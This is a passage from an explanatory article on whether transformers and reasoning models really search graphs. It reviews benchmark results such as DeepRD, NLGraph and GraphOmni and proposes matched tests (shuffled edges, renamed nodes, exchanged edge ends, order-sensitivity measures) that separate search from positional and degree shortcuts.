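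A model doesn't always need example traces to learn this kind of search. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn it from a reward for reaching the goal. The transformer first trained on trees of depth 1, where it learned to back out of a wrong leaf and avoid repeating a move. On trees of depth 2, it then learned to leave a branch after trying everything in it. Together, these skills were enough to search deeper trees.

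The order of the training trees largely replaces the example traces used elsewhere. Unlike a graph given in a prompt, the tree is hidden, and the model discovers it one move at a time, so it never has to find the right edge in a long list.

### Reasoning models on graphs with long lookahead

Large reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so they could in principle carry out such a search. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing three reasoning models, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and o3, with two ordinary ones, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. DeepSeek and OpenAI had released all five by April 2025, so the scores don't show the limits of newer models.

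On the hard questions of NLGraph, an older benchmark, o3-mini found 99 per cent of paths and R1 found 96 per cent. V3 scored 79 per cent and GPT-4o 75 per cent. But Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that these questions have an average lookahead of at most about 1.8, even though their graphs have at least 26 nodes.

The Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD) contains graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, as Saparov and colleagues count them. The start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 outgoing edges, and there are ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and number of edges. Accuracy on whole paths fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew, and it fell earlier when the start node had more outgoing edges. Reasoning models stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than ordinary models did, but their accuracy also dropped at lookaheads of about 100 to 200. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10 per cent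 of paths when the start node had two outgoing edges and none when it had more.

Running out of tokens did not cause these failures. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits, and the models tended to write less as the lookahead increased.

### Chains with no branches

DeepRD also includes chains of up to 1,536 edges, in which every node has only one way forward. A model doesn't need to search a chain, because it can find the whole path by looking up one edge at a time. The models did better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly as the chains got longer. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the edges in path order, every model was nearly perfect.

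They conclude that the models are limited by their reasoning ability, not by the number of tokens. The ordered lists are as long as the shuffled ones, which is evidence against a token limit. But a chain requires no choice between paths, so the drop must come largely from finding the next edge in a long shuffled list. When the edges are in path order, the model only has to copy the list. The drop on branching graphs therefore reflects both lookup failures and any difficulty that search adds.

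Even very rare lookup errors would matter at these lengths. If a model finds the correct edge 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it gets a chain of 300 edges right about 74 per cent of the time. Exploring eight branches of that length takes up to 2,400 lookups, and the chance of making no mistake in all 2,400 is about 9 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but accumulated errors could explain why accuracy fell earlier on graphs with more branches.

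R1's chains of thought support this explanation. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 of its failures on graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. In 20, R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path, having overlooked a necessary edge partway through (15 cases) or missed a branch at the start (5 cases). In the other 20, it gave a wrong path, and in 16 of those it had invented an edge. After missing an edge, R1 usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. Its general method was often sound, but it did not read the graph reliably enough to find the path.

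Rameshkumar and colleagues also wrote the graphs as sentences and asked only for the next step of a proof. On this version, the reasoning models began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their accuracy settled at about 50 per cent with two branches and about 25 per cent with four. Guessing would give the same scores, so they are no better than a score of zero on whole paths.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems*, found similar mistakes on nine other graph tasks. Most of the models they tested scored below 50 per cent on graphs with more than 120 nodes. They attributed the mistakes partly to errors in carrying out individual steps and poor memory for the graph. They varied graph size but not lookahead, so their scores don't measure how far ahead a model can search.

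### Reachability tests with and without reasoning

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) study the task of deciding whether one node can reach another, without having to give the path. Six of the theories they compare predict that a transformer of fixed size can't solve this task for graphs of every size, though some of these predictions rest on unproven conjectures. This is consistent with the doubling constructions above, in which a model with a fixed number of layers can look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

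Four-layer transformers trained from scratch on up to 65,536 examples failed to learn reachability even on graphs with eight nodes, where the lookahead horizon should hardly matter. They also failed to learn whether a given edge was in the list, which requires no search. They could learn this simpler task when training included an answer for every edge. So the failure on reachability may have more to do with learning to read the list than with lookahead. Saparov and colleagues' successful models had also seen more than 10,000 times as many examples.

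Altabaa and colleagues then tested five large pretrained models with reasoning switched off. At least one could check whether an edge existed in graphs with 128 nodes, but none solved reachability at that size. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5 (released August 2025) solved most of the paper's tasks at sizes up to 128, and reachability is not among the exceptions the paper names.

This result is compatible with the failures on DeepRD. A lookahead of L requires at least 2L + 1 nodes, because the path to the goal and the competing branch share only the start node. A graph with 128 nodes therefore can't have a lookahead above 63. The reasoning models in DeepRD didn't lose their ability to find whole paths until the lookahead reached about 100 to 200.

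## Tests that separate search from shortcuts

A single accuracy figure can't show how a model finds paths, but sets of matched prompts can rule out particular explanations. Path-star graphs with D = 5 and M = 5 are large enough to illustrate this. Each has 21 nodes, 20 edges and, by Saparov and colleagues' count, a lookahead of 4. To reach this size, the running example needs two more arms: 29, 63, 50, 14, 77 and 29, 38, 91, 26, 45. The goal is still 2, and the correct path is still 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

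A model that guesses the first step and then follows edges gets 20 per cent of paths right. On 200 graphs, it will get 40 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 5.7. About 95 per cent of the time, it will get between 29 and 51 right, or roughly 14 to 26 per cent, so a score of 25 per cent is no evidence of search.

Smaller samples are much less informative. DeepRD has ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and number of branches. A guesser with a 20 per cent success rate would score 40 per cent or more on a set that size about one time in eight. Ten graphs are therefore enough to detect a collapse to zero but not to distinguish weak search from luck.

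For small models trained from scratch, the number of training runs matters too. If none of five runs learns a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With eleven failed runs, the upper limit falls to 24 per cent.

### Shuffling, renaming and changing the goal

An arm-wise list is a useful starting point because a model can solve it perfectly by copying the token nine places before the goal. Shuffling all 20 edges rules out this explanation for high accuracy, because copying then works only if 29→12 comes exactly three edges before 59→2. That is true for 17 of the 380 possible pairs of positions, or about 4 per cent. The shuffle doesn't affect the one-edge lookup or rules based on edge counts.

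A random shuffle also leaves some order behind. Since only one of the 24 relative orders of an arm's edges is path order, the goal arm will be in path order in about 8 of 200 lists. Suppose a model has learned only the forward routing rule that works on causal-wise lists. It would solve those 8 and guess on the rest, for an expected accuracy of

1/24 + (23/24) × 0.2 ≈ 23 per cent,

which is within the range for guessing. The evaluator should therefore count these lists and score them separately. A guesser would get eight out of eight right only about three times in a million.

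Renaming the nodes tests for rules tied to particular names, such as the numbering pattern that Herbst and colleagues found in the matching task. It can't detect the copier, the one-edge lookup or a rule based on edge counts, because none of them depends on names. Renaming isolates the effect of names only if every edge also keeps its place in the list. Herbst and colleagues sorted the edges again after renaming the nodes, so names and positions changed together. Pretrained models may split a long number into several tokens, so each new name should have as many tokens as the one it replaces. Otherwise, renaming will change the distances in the list.

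The evaluator can also keep the list and change only the goal, using the last node of each of the five arms in turn. A model that ignores the goal will give the same answer to all five prompts and get exactly one right. If a model gets all five right, its answers can't depend on the list alone, whether through memorised node names, edge counts or a preference for the first arm. The copier still passes because it counts back from the goal. Frydenlund used graphs with several goals in training to discourage memorisation, and they work equally well as a test.

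### A wrong arm where the order points

A more direct test for the copier makes the order of the edges point to a wrong arm. Take an arm-wise list in which the arm through 41 comes before the goal arm. With the other arms left out, it reads:

29 41 | 41 17 | 17 8 | 8 33 | … 29 12 | 12 6 | 6 59 | 59 2 |

Now exchange the ends of the edges 41→17 and 12→6:

29 41 | 41 6 | 17 8 | 8 33 | … 29 12 | 12 17 | 6 59 | 59 2 |

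The correct path is now 29, 41, 6, 59, 2. But the tokens nine and seven places before the goal are both still 12, and the last mention of 29 before the goal is still followed by 12. All three versions of the positional rule therefore lead to 12, which now begins an arm that ends in 33.

The exchange changes only two tokens in the prompt and leaves every node with the same number of edges. The new goal arm is also in path order, so a model that has learned only the forward routing rule can still solve the problem. Cheng and Zhang made the same kind of exchange to study the internal states of their latent models, but it's just as useful for testing behaviour alone.

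The wrong answers also help show which method a model uses. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of the exchanged lists right. If it guessed among the four wrong neighbours on the other 30 per cent, it would choose 12 on about 7.5 per cent of all lists. If it chooses 12 on the full 30 per cent, it probably uses the positional rule on some lists and another method on the rest.

Errors have also revealed shortcuts in other tasks. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes models that did arithmetic correctly in fixed templates but failed when the premises came in random order. These models treated operations as if their order didn't matter, even when it did. That error is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the failure alone, which could have meant that the new order was harder to process.

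This test covers only the positional rules the evaluator has thought of. It also can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that counts edges, because both would score 20 per cent.

### Edge counts and graph size

In an ordinary path-star graph, all the neighbours of s have the same number of edges, so the evaluator can't tell whether a model always picks the neighbour with the most. To test for this rule, the evaluator can add a new node, 80, with a single edge into one of the neighbours. With the edge 80→12 the rule picks the correct neighbour, and with 80→41 it picks a wrong one. Adding one such edge to each of the five neighbours makes the counts equal again. None of these edges changes the paths that leave 29.

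If accuracy is the same in all three versions, edge counts don't explain the model's success. The model could still rely on another feature of the graph's shape, such as short dead ends, although a plain path-star graph has none.

A generator may leave such clues even if it was designed not to. Cheng and Zhang's matched pairs showed that some of their models relied on edge counts, although they say they controlled their generator so that no superficial feature would reveal the answer. An easy precaution is to train a simple classifier on edge counts and list positions alone. If it predicts the first step better than chance, the language model might also be able to do so from those features.

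Graph size needs a separate control, because a longer list makes each edge harder to find even when the lookahead stays the same. Two comparisons separate these difficulties:

- Add five unconnected chains of four edges each to the original graph. The list grows from 20 to 40 edges, while D stays at 5 and the lookahead at 4.
- Compare this padded graph with a path-star graph that has five arms and M = 9. Both lists have 40 edges, but the second graph has a lookahead of 8.

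A drop in the first comparison suggests that the model has trouble reading a longer list, while a drop in the second suggests trouble with lookahead. Neither drop shows which method the model uses when it succeeds. A small model trained only on lists of 20 edges may also fail on lists of 40 because the later positions are new to it, so it should train on both sizes.

Rameshkumar and colleagues used chains without branches as a similar control for models that write out their steps. Accuracy dropped on these chains, which showed that much of the difficulty came from finding edges.

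### Replacing internal states

The pair of lists with exchanged edge ends can also test what happens inside the model. If the model answers both correctly, the evaluator can run it on the original list and replace part of its internal state with the state from the exchanged list. If that part contains the result of the search so far, the answer should switch from 12 to 41. A switch to any other node suggests that the replacement only disrupted the model. As a further check, the evaluator can take the new state from a list in which two wrong arms have exchanged edge ends. The correct answer for that list is still 12, so the model's answer should not change.

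Replacing the final token's state after the last layer would switch the answer in any model that gets both lists right, whatever its method, because that state already determines the answer. Replacing states in earlier layers is more informative, especially if the evaluator exchanges edges at different distances from s, as Cheng and Zhang did to trace the forward search in their bottleneck model.

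This test can rule out that the model stores information about the path but never uses it. If a replacement fails at one location, the search may still happen elsewhere. The test also requires access to the model's internal states, which companies generally don't provide for commercial models.

### Predictions for four idealised models

The behavioural tests give different results for four simple models:

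- The copier takes the node nine tokens before the goal as its first step.
- The follower guesses a neighbour of s without using the goal.
- The degree guesser takes the neighbour with the most edges and guesses if there is a tie.
- The searcher computes the path from the edges.

All four follow edges perfectly after the first step, and they always make the same guess for the same list. The table shows the expected percentage of whole paths each would get right. The row for five goals instead shows the percentage of graphs on which the model gets all five right.

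| Test | Copier | Follower | Degree guesser | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm-wise list | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Arm-wise list, new node names | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Arm-wise list, all five goals | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Arm-wise list, exchanged edge ends | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| All edges shuffled | 4 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Shuffled, extra edge at correct neighbour | 9 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffled, extra edge at a wrong neighbour | 4 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
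| Shuffled, extra edge at every neighbour | 7 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

On shuffled lists, the copier finds the correct neighbour only by chance. Its scores rise slightly when that neighbour has an extra edge, because counting back could then land on it in two places in the list.

The four methods all score differently only in the row with an extra edge at a wrong neighbour, and even there the copier and the degree guesser are only four points apart. The copier and the searcher have the same scores in the first three rows, and the follower and the degree guesser differ only in the two rows where one neighbour has an extra edge. Real models may combine these methods, or search reliably only when the list is in a convenient order, so their scores will often fall between those in the columns.

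### Measuring sensitivity to order

Testing each graph in several orders gives more information than testing it once. Suppose there are n graphs and k reorderings of each, and the model solves graph i in mᵢ of them. Three measures are useful:

- mean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ mᵢ/k
- share solved under every reordering = the share of graphs with mᵢ = k
- flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 2mᵢ(k − mᵢ) / (k(k − 1))

The flip rate is the probability that two different, randomly chosen reorderings of the same graph give one right answer and one wrong answer.

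Two hypothetical models are tested on 200 graphs, with each graph presented in ten orders. Model A solves 120 graphs in every order and the other 80 in none. Model B solves every graph in six of the ten orders.

| | Mean accuracy | Solved under every reordering | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Model B | 60% | 0% | 53% |

Models A and B have equal means but different problems. The order of the list makes no difference to model A, so its failures must depend on the graphs or the node names, and the next test is to rename the nodes. Model B can solve every graph, but whether it does depends on the order of the list, unless its answers also vary at random.

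To measure random variation, the evaluator should repeat some prompts unchanged. Even small differences in settings can matter. Herbst and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0 and compared their accuracies with published results at 0.06. The overall accuracies were close, but those on some tasks differed by as much as 15 per cent.

The share of graphs solved under every reordering also depends on how many orders are tested. With ten orders per graph, a model that gets 95 per cent of prompts right, with independent errors, would solve only about 60 per cent of graphs in all ten. Any report of this measure should therefore state the number of orders.

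The 2,000 answers from ten orders of 200 graphs are not independent. For model A, the other nine answers on each graph add no information to the first, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give 1.1 points. Resampling whole graphs, with all their reorderings, avoids this mistake.

### Scoring any valid path

A path-star graph has only one correct path, but many other graphs have several. The score should count as correct any path that begins at s, ends at t, uses only edges in the list and doesn't repeat a node, so that it doesn't penalize a depth-first search for breaking ties by list order. For the same reason, the flip rate should count changes between right and wrong, not changes of path. If the question asks for the shortest path, a separate score can record whether the path is the shortest.

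Frydenlund's 2024 experiments scored the models while giving them the correct earlier tokens. When only one path is correct, scoring whole paths this way gives the same result as letting the model write greedily, always choosing its most likely token. A model that predicts every token correctly from the correct earlier ones will also produce that path on its own. When several paths are valid, the two methods can give different results, because the model may begin a valid path other than the stored one. In that case, the model has to write its own answer and a program has to check it.

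Long written answers add another source of error. Rameshkumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract the path from each model's final answer, so an extraction mistake could look like a failure to find the path. Checking a sample by hand would show how often this happens. Refusals and answers cut off by a token limit should also be counted separately from answers that choose a wrong arm.

### Controls in published benchmarks

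Many benchmark designers already accept more than one valid answer. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the NLGraph benchmark, in which a program checks the answers to several tasks that can have multiple solutions. For shortest paths, a valid path that isn't the shortest gets partial credit of 1/r, where r is its rank by length, so the third-shortest path gets a third of a mark. *GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) also accepts any correct shortest path or breadth-first order.

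Random baselines are less common. The GraphOmni paper compares 12 graph benchmarks and marks only three, including GraphOmni itself, as having one. Baselines matter because the score expected from guessing differs between tasks. On GraphOmni's easy questions, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 80 per cent on connectivity, against a random baseline of 67 per cent, and 55 per cent on finding cycles, against a baseline of 50 per cent. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, those scores are only about 0.37 and 0.11.

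A random baseline can also depend on search. For shortest paths, NLGraph's baseline picks at random among the valid paths between the two nodes, so those paths must already have been found. Comparing a model with this baseline shows whether the model is better than chance at choosing a short path, but not whether it needs to search. A better no-search baseline would begin at the start node, move to a random unvisited neighbour at each step, and stop at the target or a dead end. Another could always move to the neighbour with the most edges.

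Wang and colleagues suspected that models judged two nodes to be connected if the prompt mentioned both often, and they wrote two sets of questions to test this. The chain questions ask about the two ends of a chain, which are connected but have few edges and so few mentions. The clique questions ask about nodes in separate dense groups, which have many edges but aren't connected to each other. Across five ways of prompting, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, averaged 78 per cent accuracy on general questions, 55 per cent on chains and 71 per cent on cliques.

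Wang and colleagues took this as evidence of the shortcut, but the correct answer is always "yes" in the chain set and always "no" in the clique set, so a bias towards one answer could produce the same pattern. With worked examples and a chain of thought, the model scored 41 per cent on chains and 85 per cent on cliques, which is consistent with a bias towards "no". With a chain of thought but no examples, it scored 92.5 per cent on chains and 52.5 per cent on cliques, which is consistent with a bias towards "yes". The two nodes also tend to be farther apart in chains. Cheng and Zhang's matched pairs are a better control because they change the edge counts while keeping the answer and the path to it the same.

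Benchmark designers rarely control lookahead. NLGraph and GraphOmni set difficulty mainly by the number of nodes, which can be misleading. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that NLGraph's hard connectivity questions have an average lookahead below 2. DeepRD instead sets the lookahead and the number of branches, though its graphs also grow as these increase.

Edge order also gets little attention. GraphOmni's comparison of benchmarks gives the number of text formats and prompting methods in each, but not the order of the edges. The Erdős benchmark lists edges in the order of a breadth-first search from node 1. If the edges of a path-star graph were listed this way, with s as node 1, every arm would be in path order, as in a causal-wise list. Herbst and colleagues tested several edge orders on the Erdős graphs and found that shuffling the edges hurt models trained on the benchmark more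 than it hurt the others.

### What a benchmark score can support

To show what its scores mean, a path-finding benchmark should report at least the following:

- the distribution of lookahead, with the definition it uses
- the rule that orders the edges, and accuracy under other orders
- the score of a baseline that doesn't search
- whether models could write intermediate steps or run code

The last item can change what the test measures. A model that can run code needs only a few lines to run a breadth-first search, so its score depends on whether it copies the edges into the program correctly. That may be the best way to solve the problem in practice, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can find a path itself. Rameshkumar and colleagues wrote some of their graphs as sentences partly to make this harder. Written steps also matter, because they let a model spread the search over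 many forward passes.

Even a well-controlled score may not carry over to other graph tasks. On GraphOmni's hard questions, with graphs of 20 to 30 nodes, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92 per cent on connectivity (deciding whether a path exists) and 96 per cent on finding cycles, but only 32 per cent on writing out a breadth-first order and 35 per cent on finding the diameter, the greatest distance between any two nodes. Part of the gap is due to the random baselines, which range from 66 per cent for connectivity to 0 for breadth-first order. But a high score on connectivity evidently doesn't mean that a model can carry out the standard search in full.

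It's harder still to draw conclusions about planning in general. Rameshkumar and colleagues tried to connect their results to practical problems by measuring lookahead in large real-world graphs. In two of their datasets, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile, so most questions about these graphs would be easier than the ones on which the models' accuracy collapsed. For mathematical proofs, they used the number of lines in place of lookahead, and 32 lines was at the 75th percentile. This is a much weaker comparison, because many lines of a long proof may be routine.

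Planning a journey or a research project also involves uncertain outcomes, trade-offs and options that nobody has listed in advance, none of which are present in a path-star graph. If a model passed every test above, that would support a claim such as "it finds paths in star graphs with five arms of five nodes, for any order of the edges and without written steps". Claims about larger graphs, graphs of other shapes or tasks outside graphs would require new tests.
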